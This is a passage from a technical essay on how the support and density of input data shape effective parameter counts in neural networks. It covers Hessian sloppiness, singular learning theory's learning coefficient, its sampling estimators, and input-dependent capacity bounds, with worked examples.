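If the inputs lie on a surface of dimension m and the gradients vary smoothly along it, the number of balls needed grows like ε^(−m). Choosing the best radius then gives a bound that grows like α^(−m/(m+2)) as α shrinks. With m = 4, dividing α by ten multiplies the main term by at most 4.6, however many coordinates the inputs have and however many parameters the network has. (For nonlinear models there is a further factor for how the loss curves around the solution, and ReLU networks need a separate set of balls for each activation pattern that the data occupy.)

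A low intrinsic dimension therefore limits how many parameter directions can matter at a given scale, although it doesn't by itself make any parameters exactly free. In practice the bound can be far too high. For the network above, with α near 0.0003, the best covering gave a bound of 598, while the actual count was 36.7.

Anuragine and Jagadeesan (2026), in *Functional Equivalence and Geometric Diversity in Neural Network Approximations*, studied much simpler tasks, fitting small networks to a few elementary functions with and without noise. They found large groups of networks with indistinguishable outputs but different Hessian spectra, and these networks consistently had low effective rank. This suggests that low effective rank doesn't require photographs or other complicated data.

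### How much comes from the architecture

Most of the small Hessian eigenvalues in a typical network may have little to do with the data. Kühn and Rosenow (2026), in *Explaining Near-Zero Hessian Eigenvalues Through Approximate Symmetries in Neural Networks*, start from a two-layer linear network, f(x) = W₂W₁x. Only the product of the two matrices matters, as with the query and key weights of an attention head. With N inputs, N hidden units and C outputs, at most NC eigenvalues can therefore be nonzero.

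They then gradually change the activation function from linear to ReLU. Apart from rescaling each unit, it is no longer possible to change the weights without changing the network's output, but the eigenvalues that had been zero stay small. With N = 20 and C = 3, the ReLU network has 460 weights and as many eigenvalues, of which 63 are large, 20 are exactly zero because of the rescalings, and 377 are small. The inputs in this experiment are Gaussian with the same variance in every direction, so sloppy data can't explain the small eigenvalues.

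For a more realistic case they trained a three-layer ReLU network with 410,880 weights on CIFAR-10, then compared it with the linear network obtained by deleting the ReLUs. They first rescaled the inputs so that the 100 directions with the most variance, which carry 90% of it, counted equally and the others counted for much less. If we treat the others as having no variance at all, the linear network has 409,980 free directions:

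| Directions in the linear network | Number |
|---|---|
| Free on every input | 383,232 |
| Free only because the inputs barely vary there | 26,748 |
| Not free | 900 |

So 93% of the free directions come from the architecture. The ReLU network's eigenvectors split in nearly the same way. Apart from nine outliers, its 900 leading eigenvectors had almost no overlap with the linear network's free directions, and those with smaller eigenvalues lay almost entirely in the span of those directions.

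This looks like a refutation of Yang and colleagues, but I think the two results are mostly about different quantities.

 

The architecture accounts for most of the small eigenvalues, and the data determine how many large ones there are. If the data had no low-variance directions, the linear network would have 27,648 directions that are not free instead of 900. An effective dimension counts the large eigenvalues, so here the data lower it by a factor of about 30. With the original inputs instead of the rescaled ones, the boundary between large and small eigenvalues is less clear, and the freedom due to the architecture is harder to separate from the freedom due to the data.

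### Sloppy because of the task

Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2023) compared networks by their predictions in *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold*. They trained 2,296 configurations on CIFAR-10, varying the architecture, size, optimiser, regularisation and starting weights, and saved each about 70 times during training, for a total of 151,407 models. Each model's predictions on the 50,000 training images are a point in a space of 450,000 dimensions.

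Three dimensions captured 76% of the structure of the distances between these points, and 50 captured 98%. On test images, 50 dimensions captured 95%. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, they captured 96%, although that experiment had only 792 models. Larger networks followed much the same path as smaller ones of a similar design and moved along it faster.

A deep network's possible predictions fill the whole space, but those it makes during training occupy only a thin part of it. In an ordinary sloppy model, limited flexibility would explain this, since smooth functions on a bounded region stay close to low-degree polynomials. In their 2025 paper, Mao and colleagues argue that this can't be the reason in deep networks, which can fit even random labels. Linear models trained on the same images trace out a similar thin region, even though they fit the data less well, so they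 conclude that the cause lies in the task.

They work this out for linear regression. Let K be the matrix of inner products between training inputs, divided by n. It has the same nonzero eigenvalues as the sample version of E[xxᵀ]. Each step of gradient descent with step size η multiplies the vector of errors by I − ηK, so after T steps the model has removed a fraction

1 − (1 − ηλᵢ)^T

of its initial error along the ith eigenvector. This is close to 1 if λᵢ is far above 1/(ηT) and close to 0 if it is far below. Stopping after T steps thus has much the same effect as a ridge penalty with α = 1/(ηT).

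Three quantities control how many dimensions the training paths occupy:

- The slope c of the data's spectrum, with λᵢ = e^(−(i−1)c). A larger c means sloppier data.
- The size of the true weights relative to the random initial weights. If the initial weights are small, all the models start from nearly the same predictions and head towards the same targets.
- The number of steps T. Longer training lets differences between the starting weights show up along more eigenvectors, up to about ln(2ηT)/c of them. With η = 1 and T = 1,000, that is about 15 for c = 0.5 and 76 for c = 0.1.

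These interact, and sloppier data don't always give thinner paths. As an extreme example, suppose that all the eigenvalues of K are equal, so the data aren't sloppy at all, and that every model starts with zero weights. Each step then multiplies the whole error vector by the same number, so the predictions move in a straight line from zero to the targets, and the paths have one dimension.

So low-dimensional training paths are not by themselves evidence of sloppy inputs, because the starting weights matter at least as much. Mao and colleagues note that in the 2023 experiments, networks that started very far from the standard initial weights did not stay in a low-dimensional region, and that non-sloppy inputs raised the dimension further.

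Biology offers some independent support for the idea that a problem can leave parameters loosely constrained whatever mechanism solves it. In one example from *Optimization and variability can coexist* (Bauer, Bialek and colleagues, 2025), cells in a fly embryo work out their position from the levels of two proteins. The parameters are the boundaries between the levels that a cell treats as different. Using measured protein levels and no model of the cell's machinery, the team computed how much each combination of boundaries affects the information about position. The eigenvalues that measure these effects spread over a factor of ten or more. This spread comes from the problem alone, though it is modest beside the many orders of magnitude in a typical sloppy model.

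### Dependence on scaling

Rescaling the parameters changes all these counts. Consider the one-unit network v·relu(ux), with positive u and inputs uniform on [0, 1]. Its output is uvx, and its only nonzero Fisher eigenvalue is (u² + v²)/3. This is 0.67 for u = v = 1 and 33 for u = 10 and v = 0.1. The two settings give the same function on every input, but at α = 1 their effective dimensions are 0.40 and 0.97.

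Maddox and colleagues acknowledge the problem and compare only models with the same parameterisation. This is of limited help, because both settings of the one-unit network have the same parameterisation. A weight penalty does help, because among settings with the same product uv, the penalty is smallest when u = v.

The Bayesian reading turns the choice of units into an explicit assumption about the size of the coefficients. The quadratic's count of 1.78 on the narrow interval depends on assuming that they are around 1 in size. If we thought that c₁ could easily be 10 and c₂ could easily be 100, the count would be 2.98, the same as on the wide interval.

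Changing which parameters can vary has a larger effect and changes even the rank. *Same Function, Different Mechanism* (2026) reports on networks trained to add two numbers modulo 5, a task with only 25 possible inputs. An ordinary network had rank 100, the maximum, so small weight changes could move all of its outputs independently. A network whose design ties together the outputs for different inputs had rank 4. Both were right on every input. Untrained networks had the same ranks, so the ranks reflect the design, not what the networks learned.

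### Dependence on α

Sloppy spectra have no clear gap within which any α would give about the same count, so the count depends on the choice of α. With eigenvalues e^(−(i−1)c), the count grows roughly like ln(1/α)/c, so for c = 0.1 it doubles from about 46 to about 92 when α goes from 0.01 to 0.0001. In the trained network of Kharel and colleagues, lowering α from about 0.01 to about 0.0003 raised the count from 3.5 to 37. *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* (2026) has the same difficulty with small networks, whose Hessian eigenvalues decrease so gradually that it is hard to decide which to treat as zero.

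A statement such as "this network uses 0.3% of its parameters" is therefore incomplete without the value of α. Comparing networks at the same α is safer, provided that their ranking doesn't change with α. The ranking did change for the narrow interval and its endpoints.

### Training inputs and new inputs

An effective dimension computed on the training inputs describes the model at those inputs. Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, found that effective parameter counts can differ between training inputs and new ones. Their measure is based on how strongly the prediction at an input responds to the training targets, so it can be averaged over any set of inputs. For ridge regression, averaging it over the training inputs gives the sum of squares that Kharel and colleagues use.

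When the quadratic is fitted with α = 0.001 to plenty of data from [−0.1, 0.1], the count is 1.59 averaged over inputs from the same interval. Averaged over inputs from [−1, 1], it is 62, even though the model has only three parameters. Nearly all of the increase comes from the slope, c₁. An error in c₁ that is harmless when x is at most 0.1 changes the prediction ten times as much at x = 1 as at x = 0.1, and the count depends on the square of that change.

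If a model fits every training target exactly, its effective parameter count on the training inputs equals the number of training examples, because each fitted value changes one for one with its own target. Two such models trained on the same number of examples can therefore differ in this count only on new inputs.

The generalisation guarantee of Kharel and colleagues also applies only to the training inputs, where it bounds the error on fresh noisy targets. They say that extending it to new random inputs would require further assumptions about how the learned gradients depend on the data.

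## The learning coefficient: what changes with the support and what does not

An effective dimension depends on the scale α, and the choice of α is partly arbitrary. The learning coefficient λ avoids this choice by letting the scale go to zero. It describes how quickly the set of nearly optimal parameter settings shrinks as we demand a better fit.

### Volume near the best fit

Let K(w) be the excess loss, meaning the amount by which the expected loss at w exceeds the lowest value the model can reach. Let V(ε) be the volume of the parameter settings with K(w) ≤ ε. (The settings must lie in a bounded region or carry weights from a prior, or the volume could be infinite.) When K is analytic, as Levine (2026) explains in *Math for AI Safety*, the volume for small ε has the form

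V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (ln(1/ε))^(m−1),

where c is a positive constant and m is a whole number called the multiplicity. The smaller λ is, the more nearly optimal settings there are.

A model is regular if exactly one setting is optimal and the Fisher matrix at that setting has no zero eigenvalues. The settings with K ≤ ε then form roughly an ellipsoid with radii proportional to √ε. With d parameters, its volume is proportional to ε^(d/2), so λ = d/2. For other models λ is at most d/2, so 2λ acts as a parameter count that needn't be a whole number.

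Levine's simplest irregular example is K = a²b², with a and b between −1 and 1. Up to a constant, this is the excess loss of f(x) = abx when the true function is zero. Every setting with a = 0 or b = 0 is optimal, so the settings with K < ε form a cross around the two axes. Its area is 4√ε(1 + ½ ln(1/ε)), which gives λ = ½ and m = 2. At ε = 0.0001 the area is 0.22, compared with 0.0003 for the regular loss a² + b².

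For the quadratic with noise of variance one, K = ½δᵀFδ, where δ is the difference from the true coefficients. The volume is

V(ε) = (4π/3)(2ε)^(3/2) / √(det F)

on either interval, so λ = 1.5 for both. At any small ε the volume is 1,000 times larger on [−0.1, 0.1] than on [−1, 1], but λ ignores constant factors. When the inputs are only −0.1 and 0.1, the nearly optimal settings form a tube along the free direction. Its length doesn't depend on ε and its cross-section is proportional to ε, so λ = 1. The learning coefficient therefore registers the exact agreement at the two points and misses the near agreement on the narrow interval.

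### The free energy formula

Sumio Watanabe, who founded singular learning theory, showed why λ matters for Bayesian learning. The free energy of a model with prior φ on n observations is

Fₙ = −ln ∫ exp(−nLₙ(w)) φ(w) dw,

where Lₙ is the average negative log-probability of the observations. It is low if the model, averaged over the prior, predicted the data well. Watanabe's formula is

Fₙ = nLₙ(w*) + λ ln n − (m − 1) ln ln n + a remainder that stays bounded,

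where w* is an optimal setting. The λ ln n term is a penalty for complexity. With n observations, the data can't rule out settings whose excess loss is below about 1/n. These settings have a prior volume of about n^(−λ), and minus the logarithm of that volume is λ ln n. For regular models the penalty is ½d ln n, as in the Bayesian information criterion, a standard score for comparing models.

Levine's version of the result assumes that the model is analytic, that it can represent the true distribution exactly, and that the log-likelihood satisfies a mild condition on its variance. Under these assumptions, predictions that average over the posterior have an expected error of about λ/n. This error is averaged over new inputs from the same distribution, so a small λ doesn't guarantee a small error on inputs outside the support.

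In the quadratic example, near agreement affects the bounded remainder of the free energy, which doesn't grow with n. Moving the inputs from the wide interval to the narrow one makes the determinant of F a million times smaller, which lowers Fₙ by ½ ln(10⁶), or 6.9. Moving them from the narrow interval to its endpoints lowers Fₙ by ½ ln n, apart from a constant. The ½ ln n term is also 6.9 at a million observations, but it keeps growing with n.

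### Reweighting the inputs

Suppose that the loss is squared error, with noise of variance one, and that some setting w* gives the true function exactly. Then

K(w) = ½ E[D(x, w)²], with D(x, w) = f(x, w) − f(x, w*),

where the average is over the input distribution.

Multiplying the input density by factors that all lie between two positive numbers c₁ and c₂ leaves λ unchanged. The new excess loss K′ satisfies c₁K ≤ K′ ≤ c₂K, so the settings with K′ ≤ ε include all those with K ≤ ε/c₂ and lie among those with K ≤ ε/c₁. The volumes of these last two sets both shrink like ε^λ, so the volume of the settings with K′ ≤ ε does too.

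For example, the earlier mixture draws one input in ten thousand from [−1, 1] and the rest from [−0.1, 0.1]. Its density is between 0.0001 and about 10 times the uniform density on [−1, 1], so both distributions have λ = 1.5.

*Ideal-Theoretic Strategies for Asymptotic Approximation of Marginal Likelihood Integrals* (Lin, 2010) gives the general principle that two analytic functions have the same λ if each is at most a constant times the other. The volume comparison doesn't require analyticity, so it also applies to ReLU networks whenever λ exists.

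### Removing inputs

Suppose we remove some of the inputs and keep a set that had probability P > 0. The old average of D² included the remaining inputs with total weight P, so K′ ≤ K/P. Every setting with K ≤ Pε then has K′ ≤ ε. The volume of nearly optimal settings therefore can't shrink by more than a constant factor, so λ cannot rise. It can fall, because some parameter changes may affect only the inputs we removed, and so K has no matching bound in terms of K′.

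This argument fails when P = 0, as for a curve in a plane or the endpoints of an interval. For analytic models, an algebraic argument covers this case.

### Analytic models depend only on an ideal

The ideal generated by a set of functions of w consists of all sums h₁g₁ + … + hₖgₖ, where the g's are in the set and the h's are any analytic functions of w. Lin proves that if K is comparable to a sum of squares g₁² + … + gₖ², then λ depends only on the ideal that the g's generate. If another function g is in this ideal, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

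g² ≤ (h₁² + … + hₖ²)(g₁² + … + gₖ²).

The h's stay bounded on a bounded, closed parameter region. So if two sets generate the same ideal, each set's sum of squares is at most a constant times the other's, and both sets give the same λ.

For a finite support, the generators g are the output differences D(x, w), one for each input. Removing inputs removes generators, so the ideal gets smaller or stays the same, and half of Lin's argument shows that λ can't rise.

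Let δ₀, δ₁ and δ₂ be the differences in the quadratic's three coefficients. Any three distinct inputs generate the ideal of δ₀, δ₁ and δ₂, for which λ = 1.5. The inputs −0.1 and 0.1 generate only the ideal of δ₁ and δ₀ + 0.01δ₂, for which λ = 1.

Lin's theorem is about finitely many functions, but an interval has infinitely many inputs. The following extension, which isn't in Lin's paper, applies to a bounded support and a model that is analytic in inputs and parameters together:

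- Near w*, the output differences for all inputs in the support generate an ideal that already has finitely many generators g₁, …, gᵣ. Choose as few as possible.
- Write D(x, w) as the sum of gⱼ(w)eⱼ(x, w). A standard division theorem for power series lets us choose the eⱼ to be continuous in x and w.
- At w*, the functions e₁, …, eᵣ are linearly independent on the support, since otherwise fewer generators would have been enough. The matrix of averages E[eᵢeⱼ] is therefore positive definite at w* and nearby.
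- Since 2K is the sum of gᵢgⱼE[eᵢeⱼ] over all i and j, it lies between two positive multiples of g₁² + … + gᵣ².

So for these models, λ depends on the support only through the ideal, and it doesn't depend on the density. A density that falls to zero at the edge of the support gives the same λ as a uniform one. It also follows that restricting the support to any smaller set, even a thin one, can't raise λ.

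A further argument, also not in Lin's paper, shows that every open region gives the same λ if the input space is connected. Around a point x₀ of a small region, D has a power series in x − x₀ whose coefficients are functions of w. Each coefficient is a limit of combinations of output differences at inputs in the region. An ideal of convergent power series contains the limits of its elements, so the coefficients are in the small region's ideal, and so is D(x, w) for every x where the series converges. Repeating this from one ball to the next extends the result to every input, much as in the argument for exact agreement. For example, a tanh network has the same λ on a cube with sides of one millionth as on a cube with sides of one.

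Published formulas for λ fit this pattern. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) gives an upper bound on λ for networks with one hidden layer of analytic units. The bound depends on the numbers of inputs, units and outputs and on the powers that occur in the activation's Taylor series. When the activation is not a polynomial, the inputs meet the bound's conditions if their density is positive throughout some open region around zero, however small. Kurumadani notes that discrete and degenerate input distributions need separate treatment.

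One worked example is a network with one input, four tanh units without biases and one output, where the true function is tanh(x). The network has eight parameters, so a regular model of this size would have λ = 4. Around the parameter setting where one unit computes tanh(x) and the other three have zero weights, the formula gives 11/6, or about 1.83, which matches the known exact value.

The useful unit's two weights each contribute ½ to the learning coefficient. The surplus units' contribution depends on their three input weights and on the exponents in the Taylor series of tanh, which are 1, 3, 5 and so on. The formula counts how many of these exponents, taken in order, add up to 3, the number of input weights, and allows a fraction of the last one. The first exponent accounts for 1, and the remaining 2 is two thirds of the second exponent. The count is therefore 1 + 2/3 = 5/3, and the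 surplus units contribute half of that, or 5/6.

Finite supports can lower this value. If the only inputs are −1 and 1, the network's output at −1 is always minus its output at 1, so only one output difference matters. That difference changes at a nonzero rate with the useful unit's outgoing weight, which gives λ = ½. If the only inputs are 1 and 2, λ = 1.

Restricting the support doesn't always lower λ, even when it leaves a single point. For example, suppose the model is f(x) = a·tanh(bx) and the true function is zero. At any nonzero input, the difference between the model and the true function is ab times a factor that is never zero, so the ideal consists of the multiples of ab. A support of one nonzero point therefore gives λ = ½, the same as the whole interval.

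### Programs on a finite set of inputs

In *Programs as Singularities*, Murfet and Troiani (2026) study λ for computer programs with a finite set of inputs. Their programs are Turing machines, idealised computers that follow a table of rules. To get continuous parameters, they replace each entry in the table with a probability distribution over possible entries. An ordinary program is then a point in a continuous space of noisy programs, and K measures how the noise affects its answers.

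They first mix a little randomness into the truth and the model, so that no answer has probability zero, and then show that K is comparable to the average, over the inputs, of the squared probability of a wrong answer. For each way of disturbing the program, an influence function gives the rate at which the probability of a wrong answer rises on each input. The rank of the Hessian is the number of linearly independent influence functions on the input set. This number doesn't depend on how the inputs are weighted, as long as all the weights are positive. Removing an input lowers the rank by one or leaves it unchanged, as for the Jacobian of a model with one output.

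One of their programs has 30 parameters and decides whether a string of A's and B's contains an A. To second order, 24 of the parameters have no effect on the answers, and two independent ways of changing the other six have effects that cancel out, so the Hessian has rank 4. λ is at least half this rank and at most half the parameter count, so it lies between 2 and 15, and higher-order terms determine its exact value.

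Assuming finitely many inputs is not very restrictive here, because a machine that runs for a fixed number of steps can read only a limited stretch of its tape, so only finitely many input patterns can affect its answer. Murfet and Troiani also stress that λ depends on the program and not just on the function it computes. Two programs that are correct on every input can have different λ, and with enough data the Bayesian posterior favours the one with the smaller λ.

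### ReLU networks

Kurumadani reports that Miki Aoyagi derived the learning coefficient for ReLU activations in 2025. The rules for bounded reweighting and for removing inputs still hold for ReLU networks, because they compare only volumes. The result about open regions fails, as the earlier example relu(x) + v·relu(x − 2) shows when v is nonzero and all the weights and biases are free to vary. On [−3, 3], the positions of the two kinks and the change of slope at each describe the function, so λ = 2. On [−1, 1], the second unit always outputs zero, so λ = 1.

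If we replace each ReLU with the softplus function from the earlier example, λ is 3 on both intervals, because all six parameters of the smooth network have independent effects. Even rescaling a unit's parameters changes the function. On [−1, 1], this very small change of activation function triples λ.

With ReLU units, even the density can change λ if it falls to zero. Take

f(x) = relu(x − 1 + t) + relu(−x − 1 − t),

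which has one parameter, t, and suppose that its true value is 0. The kinks then lie at −1 and 1. Changing t moves both of them in the same direction, so on [−1, 1] one of the units switches on near an edge. Direct calculation gives:

| Inputs | Excess loss for small t > 0 | λ |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform on [−2, 2] | about t²/4 | 1/2 |
| Uniform on [−1, 1] | t³/12 | 1/3 |
| On [−1, 1], with density falling linearly from 1 at the centre to 0 at the edges | t⁴/24 | 1/4 |
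| Uniform on [−0.9, 0.9] | 0 | 0 |

The loss is the same at t and −t. The two distributions on [−1, 1] have the same support but different λ, which is possible because the reweighting factors have no positive lower bound near the edges. An analytic model with one parameter can't have λ = 1/3, because its excess loss must start with an even power of t.

For a finite set of inputs, Bona-Pellissier and colleagues showed that the rank of the Jacobian is constant around almost every setting of a ReLU network's parameters. If the true parameters are such a setting, the outputs near it depend on exactly r independent local coordinates, where r is the rank, so λ = r/2.

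### When no setting fits the truth exactly

All of these results assume that the model can represent the true function on the support. If it can't, K is the average of squared output differences plus a term that multiplies the model's errors by the changes in its outputs. This extra term can be positive or negative.

The rules can fail when the model can't fit the true function. Bounded reweighting can then change λ, and shrinking the support can raise it. For example, let the true function be x and the model be f(x) = w², which gives the same output for every input. Up to a constant that doesn't depend on w, the expected loss is ½w⁴ − w²E[x]. For inputs uniform on [−1, 1], E[x] is zero, so the excess loss is ½w⁴ and λ = ¼. Giving slightly more weight to the negative inputs makes E[x] negative. The leading term of the excess loss is then a positive multiple of w², and λ rises to ½. Removing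 the positive inputs altogether also makes E[x] negative and raises λ to ½.

Trained networks rarely fit the truth exactly, so this is one reason why their measured values can respond to the density of the data.

### Estimating λ from samples

Calculating λ by hand is feasible only for small models. For networks, researchers usually estimate the local learning coefficient, which is λ for the neighbourhood of one solution w*. Edmund Lau and colleagues introduced the standard estimator, which Chen and Murfet (2025) describe in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*. It samples settings near w* with probability proportional to

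exp(−nβLₙ(w) − ½γ‖w − w*‖²)

and computes

λ̂ = nβ(average of Lₙ(w) over the samples − Lₙ(w*)).

The number γ controls how closely the sampler stays to w*. The number β is an inverse temperature, which Lau and colleagues set to 1/ln n. In practice the sampler is gradient descent with random noise added to each step.

The estimator works because the volume of parameter settings with excess loss near ε is proportional to ε^(λ−1) when ε is small. Weighting these settings by exp(−nβε) gives an average excess loss of λ/(nβ), and multiplying by nβ recovers λ. This holds only if nβ is large enough to keep the sampled settings at small ε, where the proportionality applies.

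For the quadratic we can work out what the estimator gives before that point. The sampling distribution is Gaussian, and the result is

λ̂ = ½ Σ λᵢ/(λᵢ + α), with α = γ/(nβ),

where the λᵢ are the Fisher eigenvalues. This is half the effective dimension at the scale α. With γ = 1 and β = 1/ln n, and ignoring the difference between the sample's Fisher matrix and that of the full distribution, the estimates are:

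| Inputs | 36 observations | 9,100 | 17 million | True λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform on [−1, 1] | 1.06 | 1.49 | 1.50 | 1.5 |
| Uniform on [−0.1, 0.1] | 0.47 | 0.89 | 1.45 | 1.5 |
| −0.1 or 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1 |
| One in 10,000 from [−1, 1], the rest from [−0.1, 0.1] | 0.47 | 0.90 | 1.48 | 1.5 |

With 9,100 observations, the mixture gives almost the same estimate as the narrow interval, although its support is the whole wide interval. As with the effective dimension, the two endpoints look slightly more complex than the interval between them. The estimate therefore reflects the near agreement that λ does not, but it also depends on n, β and γ. Chen and Murfet note that researchers often choose a β other than 1/ln n because the sampler behaves better, so estimates from different sampler settings are not directly comparable.

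### Rare patterns in text

Chen and Murfet study the same effect in models of sequences, such as text. The probabilities of each possible next token given the current one form a table, with a row for each current token and a column for each next token. A singular value decomposition writes this table as a sum of simpler patterns, each with its own strength. Chen and Murfet call these patterns modes, and use tensor decompositions to extend them to longer sequences. Dropping the weak modes gives a simplified distribution, which they call the effective true distribution.

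If a trained network's gradients respond very little to the long tail of weak modes in the data distribution, estimates of the local learning coefficient are insensitive to modes below a threshold that depends on the data. An estimate then describes the loss for a simplified distribution that leaves out those modes. The condition on the gradients is an assumption and could fail for some trained networks.

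The inverse temperature β controls how weak a parameter direction can be and still be counted. In the formula for the quadratic, raising β tenfold divides α by ten, so weaker directions are counted, just as they would be if extra data raised nβ tenfold. Chen and Murfet use the threshold to explain why researchers get reliable estimates at parameter settings that aren't true minima of the expected loss, since the estimator does not detect the weak patterns that such a network has failed to learn.

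### Transformers trained on more or fewer tasks

Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, measured how estimates of the learning coefficient change with the variety of the training data. They trained transformers with 2.65 million parameters on sequences of 16 examples. Each example has an eight-dimensional input x and a number y = t·x plus noise, with the same vector t throughout the sequence. The network predicts each y from its x and the earlier examples. For each sequence, they drew the vector t, called the task, from a fixed list of M tasks. M ranged from 1 to 32,768 across runs, and one further run used a new task for every sequence.

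A network can solve this problem in two ways. It can memorise the list of M training tasks, work out which ones fit the examples so far, and average their predictions, which is optimal when M is finite. Or it can use ridge regression, which ignores the list and also works for new tasks. After training, the networks behaved like the memorising method for M up to 128 and like ridge regression for M of 362 or more. Those trained on 182 or 256 tasks were in between. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) describes earlier experiments with the same kind of threshold.

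For M from 16 to 128, the networks first moved towards ridge regression and then away from it, so their error on new tasks fell and later rose. Carroll and colleagues explain this with the free energy formula. Suppose that memorising has a lower loss than ridge regression by Δℓ but a higher learning coefficient by Δλ. The formula favours ridge regression while

(ln n)/n > Δℓ/Δλ

and memorising after that. If Δℓ were 0.001 and Δλ were 50, the switch would come at about 670,000 observations.

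The measurements partly support this explanation. As M grew, the loss advantage of memorising shrank and the estimated λ of the memorising networks rose, passing that of the ridge networks at around the values of M where the detour through ridge regression began. But above M = 32 the estimate stopped rising, which Carroll and colleagues had not expected. They suggest that the networks may not have fully approximated the memorising method.

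Applying the formula to training is also a problem, because it describes Bayesian learning from n observations, whereas these networks learned by gradient descent, so training time has to stand in for n. The formula implies that ridge regression should eventually give way to memorising however large M is, but above the threshold the networks never made that switch. Carroll and colleagues list limited capacity, too little training and a real difference between gradient descent and Bayesian learning among the possible reasons, but reach no conclusion.

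A larger support can't explain the rising estimates. The inputs and the noise are Gaussian, so every sequence of numbers is possible even with only one task. Adding tasks changes the distribution over sequences and the best prediction for a given sequence. The rules for reweighting and removing inputs apply when the true function stays the same, but here it changes with M. The experiment therefore shows that more varied data can lead a network to a more complex solution by giving it more to learn. It doesn't show that the same solution becomes more complex on a wider range of inputs.

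## Capacity bounds that depend on the inputs

The learning coefficient describes Bayesian learning with many observations. For a single fitted model and a fixed sample size, learning theory usually starts from the capacity of a class of functions, which measures how many different outputs the functions can produce. A good fit to the training data is strong evidence of accuracy on new data if the class can fit only a few kinds of targets on n inputs, but weak evidence if it can fit almost any targets. This argument depends only on the outputs for inputs that occur, so we can measure capacity on the support or on the sample.

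### Labellings on a support

The VC dimension of a class of classifiers is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can shatter, meaning label in every possible way. The restricted VC dimension is the size of the largest such set within the support of the input distribution.

Take linear classifiers through the origin, which give the label 1 if w·x > 0 and 0 otherwise. If the support spans a k-dimensional subspace, the restricted VC dimension is exactly k:

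- The support contains k linearly independent inputs. Some w gives any chosen values of w·x on them, so all 2^k labellings occur.
- Any k + 1 inputs in the subspace satisfy a relation Σ aᵢxᵢ = 0 with at least one positive aᵢ. No w can give the label 1 to exactly the inputs with positive aᵢ, because Σ aᵢ(w·xᵢ) would then be positive, when it has to be zero.

With high probability, the error rate on new inputs exceeds the training error rate by at most a constant times √(k/n), where k is the dimension of the space the inputs span and n is the number of observations. The number of input coordinates doesn't appear in the bound. For 10,000 observations of inputs with a million coordinates, √(k/n) is 10 if the inputs span the whole space and 0.045 if they span 20 dimensions. The guarantee holds even if nobody knows which 20-dimensional subspace contains the data.

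Like rank, the restricted VC dimension reflects only exact restrictions. Taking the sign of the quadratic gives a linear classifier with the features 1, x and x². Its restricted VC dimension is 3 on both intervals and 2 on the two endpoints. A support that extends even a billionth of a unit in every other direction has the full VC dimension.

### Fitting random signs

The empirical Rademacher complexity uses the n sampled inputs and takes the size of the outputs into account. Give each input a random sign σᵢ, +1 or −1 with equal probability, and find the function in the class F whose outputs match the signs best. The complexity is the average match:

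R = E[ max over f in F of (1/n) Σ σᵢ f(xᵢ) ].

A textbook result says that, for losses between 0 and 1, every function's expected loss exceeds its training loss by at most 2R plus a term of order 1/√n, with high probability. (This version assumes that the loss never changes faster than the output.)

For linear functions f(x) = w·φ(x) with |w| ≤ B, we can bound R in two steps. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the best match is B/n times the length of the vector Σ σᵢφ(xᵢ). The average length is at most the square root of the average squared length, which is Σ |φ(xᵢ)|² because the random signs make the cross terms average to zero. With G for the second-moment matrix of the features, (1/n) Σ φ(xᵢ)φ(xᵢ)ᵀ, this gives

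R ≤ B √(tr G / n).

For the quadratic, G is the Fisher matrix. Replacing sample averages by averages over each distribution gives:

| Inputs | tr G | Bound, in units of B/√n | Same bound without the constant feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform on [−1, 1] | 1.533 | 1.24 | 0.73 |
| Uniform on [−0.1, 0.1] | 1.003 | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| −0.1 or 0.1 | 1.010 | 1.01 | 0.10 |

Narrowing the interval tenfold lowers the bound by only a fifth, because the constant feature contributes 1 to the trace on every support, while the combined contribution of x and x² falls from 0.53 to 0.003. The trace measures how large the outputs can be, not how many independent ways they can vary, so one feature with a mean square of 1 gives the same bound as a thousand features with a mean square of 0.001 each.

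A local version of the complexity brings the count back. After fitting, only functions whose outputs are close to those of the best one are still serious candidates, so let w be the difference between a candidate and the best function. Require |w| ≤ B and also a mean squared output wᵀGw of at most r. Then wᵀ(G/r + I/B²)w ≤ 2, and repeating the derivation with this quadratic form in place of |w|² gives

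R ≤ √(2r d(α)/n), with α = r/B².

Here d(α) is the effective dimension. For B = 1 and r = 0.001, it is 2.98, 1.78 and 1.91 on the three supports. Local capacity therefore changes when the support narrows, but like effective dimension, it depends on a choice of scale.

For deep networks, the corresponding bounds long used only the product of the weight matrices' norms. If each of ten layers can double the length of some vector, the product is 1,024, even if no training input is stretched that much. Wei and Ma (2019), in *Data-dependent Sample Complexity of Deep Neural Networks via Lipschitz Augmentation*, note that this exponential growth with depth is unavoidable for Rademacher bounds based only on the norms. They replaced the product with the lengths of the hidden-layer vectors and the sensitivity of each layer to earlier ones, both measured on the training data. Their bound grows polynomially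 with these quantities and with depth, and doesn't depend on width.

Bounds that depend on the inputs are difficult to prove because the standard theory requires a class of functions chosen before seeing the data. Wei and Ma avoided this problem by changing the loss. Their new loss rises to its maximum of 1 on any input where a layer's vector or sensitivity is too large. It equals the original loss on the training data and is never below it elsewhere, so a bound on the new loss is also a bound on the original. The result applies to smooth activations.

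### Intrinsic dimension in place of input dimension

The bounds above take the class of functions as given. Another approach is to assume only that the true function is smooth and work out how many observations a network needs to learn it. If the function has D input coordinates and smoothness β (roughly, β bounded derivatives), the usual result is that the mean squared error falls like n^(−2β/(2β+D)) with n observations, so the network needs many more observations as D grows.

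Nakada and Imaizumi (2019) proved in *Adaptive Approximation and Generalization of Deep Neural Network with Intrinsic Dimensionality* that D can be replaced by any number d above the Minkowski dimension of the support. A set has Minkowski dimension s if the number of cubes of side ε needed to cover it grows like ε^(−s) as ε shrinks. The support needn't be smooth, because this dimension is also defined for sets like the jagged Koch curve, where it is about 1.26. It is 1 for a smooth curve and 0 for a finite set.

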